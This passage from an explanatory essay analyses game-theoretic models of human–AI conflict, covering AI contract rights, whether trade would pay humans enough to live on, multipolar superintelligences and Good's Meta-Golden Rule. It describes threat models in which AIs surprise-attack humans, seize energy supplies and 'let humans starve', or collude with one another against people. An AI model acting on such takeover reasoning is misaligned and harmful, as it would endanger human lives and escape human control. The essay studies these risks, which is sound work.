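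This peace is fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no such right could solve it. The AIs would need at least 1,000 to obey, and the humans would need at least 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, but the two sides would have only 3,999 to share.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because the loser would have no court left to turn to. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals each side has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack.

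That calculation gives future deals the same value as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just increase the number of deals needed, but sometimes no number would be enough. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3,000. It is worth more than 5,000 only if the drop per deal is less than 0.06%. With one deal a day, this means valuing a benefit a year away at 80% or more of the same benefit today. Larger or more frequent deals would lower that percentage.

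Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by trying to trade. Let *W* be the total value of trade, and suppose one side thinks the other will choose trade with probability *p*. Trading is then worth *pW*, and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is better if

*p* > 1,000/(*W* − 4,000).

If *W* is 5,001, each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will choose peace. If *W* is 6,000, each must be more than 50% sure, and if *W* is 30,000, about 4% is enough. Contracts therefore make peace much safer when the future gains far exceed the gains from an attack than when they barely exceed them. Salib and Goldstein add that the law could be a focal point, giving each side a reason to expect peace from the other.

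As with cooperation in the repeated border game, the peace also depends on there being no known last deal.

### Two sides that already need each other

We can extend the model by supposing that humans and AIs already depend on each other when the game begins. If AIs ran the supply chains and humans maintained the data centres, the winner of a war would lose the other side's work. If this lowers the value of a successful surprise attack from 5,000 to 2,500, peace becomes an equilibrium even in a single round, because neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Each side then prefers peace if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be peaceful.

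This works only if each side depends on the other. If humans need the AIs but the AIs could manage alone, an attack is still worth 5,000 to the AIs, so they attack whatever the humans do. The humans can foresee this, so they attack too. Making human society rely on AI would therefore not be enough to produce peace in this model.

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, discuss a model by Totschnig in which humans can also surrender before the AIs act, and both sides prefer cooperation to victory. Totschnig argues that humans should surrender if the AIs are reasonably likely to be cooperative. With Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, surrender might be worth 3,000 if the AIs were cooperative and 0 otherwise, so it would be better than a mutual attack if the chance of cooperation were above one third. Mossakowski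 and Grass object that the model gives each side only one turn and leaves out ways for humans to show that they want to cooperate.

Mossakowski and Grass prefer to change what counts as an equilibrium. In a Berge equilibrium, each player chooses what is best for the other. Humans and AIs then both choose peace, because an attack always lowers the other's payoff. Mossakowski and Grass say this requires each side to know what the other wants, believe the other is trying to help, and be able to detect betrayal. In their view, current AI development meets none of these conditions. Another difficulty is that if humans and AIs wanted to help each other, their payoffs would already reflect this, and ordinary game theory would predict peace too.

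### Would trade pay humans enough to live on?

In Salib and Goldstein's model, peace lasts only as long as humans have something to sell. They argue that comparative advantage could ensure humans still do, even if AIs became better at every kind of work. Their example is Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Doing the taxes herself would cost Alice $500 in lost earnings, so she hires Betty.

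The same reasoning could apply to an AI that does repairs a hundred times faster than a person. Suppose it can spend an hour of computing on 100 repairs or on other work worth 600 units of energy. It then gives up 6 units for each repair it does itself. A person can do one repair an hour, or produce 2 units of energy in that time by working alone. Both gain if the AI gives the person between 2 and 6 units per repair. At 5 units per repair, a person who works eight hours a day earns 40 units instead of 16.

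Even at the highest price the AI would pay, a day's work earns a person only 48 units. If it takes 60 units a day to keep that person alive, they will die despite gaining from the trade. Comparative advantage explains why two parties can both gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that either will earn enough to live.

Progress in AI could raise or lower this wage. If the AI's other work became ten times as valuable and its repairs got no faster, it would pay up to 60 units per repair, and a person could earn up to 480 units a day. Salib and Goldstein have this sort of case in mind when they suggest humans could become immensely wealthy. But if the AI became ten times faster at repairs and its other work stayed the same, it would give up only 0.6 units of other work to do a repair itself, so the person would do better working alone and trade would stop.

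The outcome also depends on which resource the AI is short of. If it lacks computer chips but has plenty of energy, it can give people the energy they need in exchange for work. If it lacks energy, it competes with people for it. In the example, a person uses 60 units of energy a day and does repairs worth at most 48 to the AI, so the AI would gain at least 12 units a day by taking the energy and doing the repairs itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in this case, and that the AI would have a strong incentive to seize power production and "let humans starve in the dark".

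A shortage of chips might not last either. AIs can copy themselves onto any chips they build, so if cheaper chips brought the cost of a repair down to 1 unit, no AI would pay a person more than 1 unit to do it.

AIs might want something from people that machines could not supply. Salib and Goldstein speculate that training on human writing might make AIs prefer humans for certain tasks, and Mossakowski and Grass hope that human creativity and unpredictability would interest them. These preferences would make AIs willing to pay people more, but nobody knows whether AIs would develop them, or keep them as the AIs changed.

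People could also live on property instead of wages. Someone who owned a power station yielding 100 units a day would not need to do repairs. That income would depend on the AIs respecting the person's ownership, even if they no longer needed the person's work.

### Are several superintelligences safer than one?

*The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, tentatively concludes that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one, partly because one might defend humans if another mistreated them. The paper adds that humans might also matter as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

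People's safety depends largely on how many friendly AIs it takes to protect them. If each of ten AIs independently has a 10% chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If one friendly AI is enough, people are much safer with ten AIs than with one.

Now suppose that each AI has a 90% chance of being friendly, but that a single hostile one could destroy humanity, perhaps because weapons give attackers a large advantage. A singleton would be safe 90% of the time. Ten AIs would all be friendly only 35% of the time, so having ten would be far more dangerous than having one.

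Both calculations assume that the AIs' values are independent. If developers used the same flawed method to train all ten, the AIs might all be friendly or all hostile, and having more of them would make no difference.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, and say that having several AIs becomes safer as such wars become less likely. But peace between AIs could also be dangerous for humans. Suppose two blocs of AIs each control 49% of the world's power, humans control 2%, and any group with a majority can impose its terms on the rest. Neither bloc has a majority, so each may offer humans a good deal to join it. But the blocs can also agree with each other and leave the humans out. If one bloc grew to 51%, it would not need anyone's help, and the humans' 2% would give them no bargaining power.

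The AIs might find it easier to agree with each other than with humans. They could read one another's code or build a joint successor, whereas people cannot show anyone a readable copy of how they make decisions. Salib and Goldstein similarly worry that if AIs could multiply freely and coordinate easily with their copies, contract rights might no longer give them enough reason to stay peaceful. The two researchers therefore advise against giving AIs rights to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

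A friendly AI could try to give the others resources in exchange for leaving humans alone. Suppose humans hold 18 units of resources, which nine indifferent AIs could seize and divide equally, and each AI would use up 1.5 units in doing so. Each would gain 0.5 units overall, so the friendly AI would need to give the nine a little over 4.5 units in total. If each AI used up only 0.5 units, the friendly AI would need to give them over 13.5, which might be more than it had. Offering resources could also encourage the others to make threats, because they would know that the friendly AI would give up resources to keep people safe.

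### Kindness to the weak

The statistician I. J. Good suggested a rule that would protect humans even if they had nothing to offer. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) paraphrases this "Meta-Golden Rule" as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge found the idea wonderful but paradoxical, since its "game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate", and said most of his friends did not believe it. Still, he thought that if humans could follow the rule, this might be evidence of how plausible such kindness is in our universe.

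Suppose there is a series of agents, each stronger than the last. When an agent is kind to a weaker one, this lowers its payoff by 1 unit, and kindness from a stronger one raises it by 20. If stronger agents are kind only to those who have followed the rule of being kind to weaker agents, an agent gains by following it whenever it has more than a 5% chance of meeting a stronger agent that can check its record. The stronger agent may follow the rule too, because it may meet one stronger than itself.

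There is also an equilibrium in which every agent is selfish. If each agent expects the others to be selfish, kindness lowers its payoff by 1 and earns nothing in return. The rule also fails if everyone knows which agent is the strongest. That agent has no stronger agent to impress, so it has no selfish reason to be kind. The second strongest can then expect no reward for kindness, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker agent, down to humans.

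The rule would therefore work better among several superintelligences, each of which might fall behind a rival, than under a singleton sure of its position. A singleton might still worry about meeting a stronger civilisation in space, but it would have to think this likely enough to make following the rule worthwhile.

Humans might not benefit from the rule even if AIs followed it. Salib and Goldstein cite the large-scale mistreatment of animals in factory farms to show that people rarely grant rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice. A superintelligence that judged humans by how they treated their inferiors could use the same evidence against them.

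### The search for a stable arrangement

*Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes a 2025 workshop, one of a series on what happens after AGI, where speakers disagreed about whether competition between states would harm their citizens. Morgan MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own people badly. Liam Patell replied with a model of two states that has an equilibrium in which both maintain their citizens' welfare. As in other games with many equilibria, the existence of a good one doesn't show that the states would reach it.

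Richard Ngo assumed that future beings would differ greatly in power and intelligence, and argued that they should aim for healthy unequal relationships, like the one between a parent and child. This would require the stronger side to care about the weaker one, and most of the models here do not include such care.

The organiser found no especially plausible proposal for how the world could develop after AGI while respecting human interests. The organiser doesn't treat disaster as certain, but writes that the best plan still seems to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". This is one organiser's opinion, not a conclusion the participants agreed on.

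Millidge was among the speakers announced for a second workshop that December. A third was set for Berkeley in May 2026, and its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, still listed as an open question whether any equilibria would "preserve non-competitive human values". The planned talks included Paul Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future" and Anton Leicht on "The Permanent Periphery".
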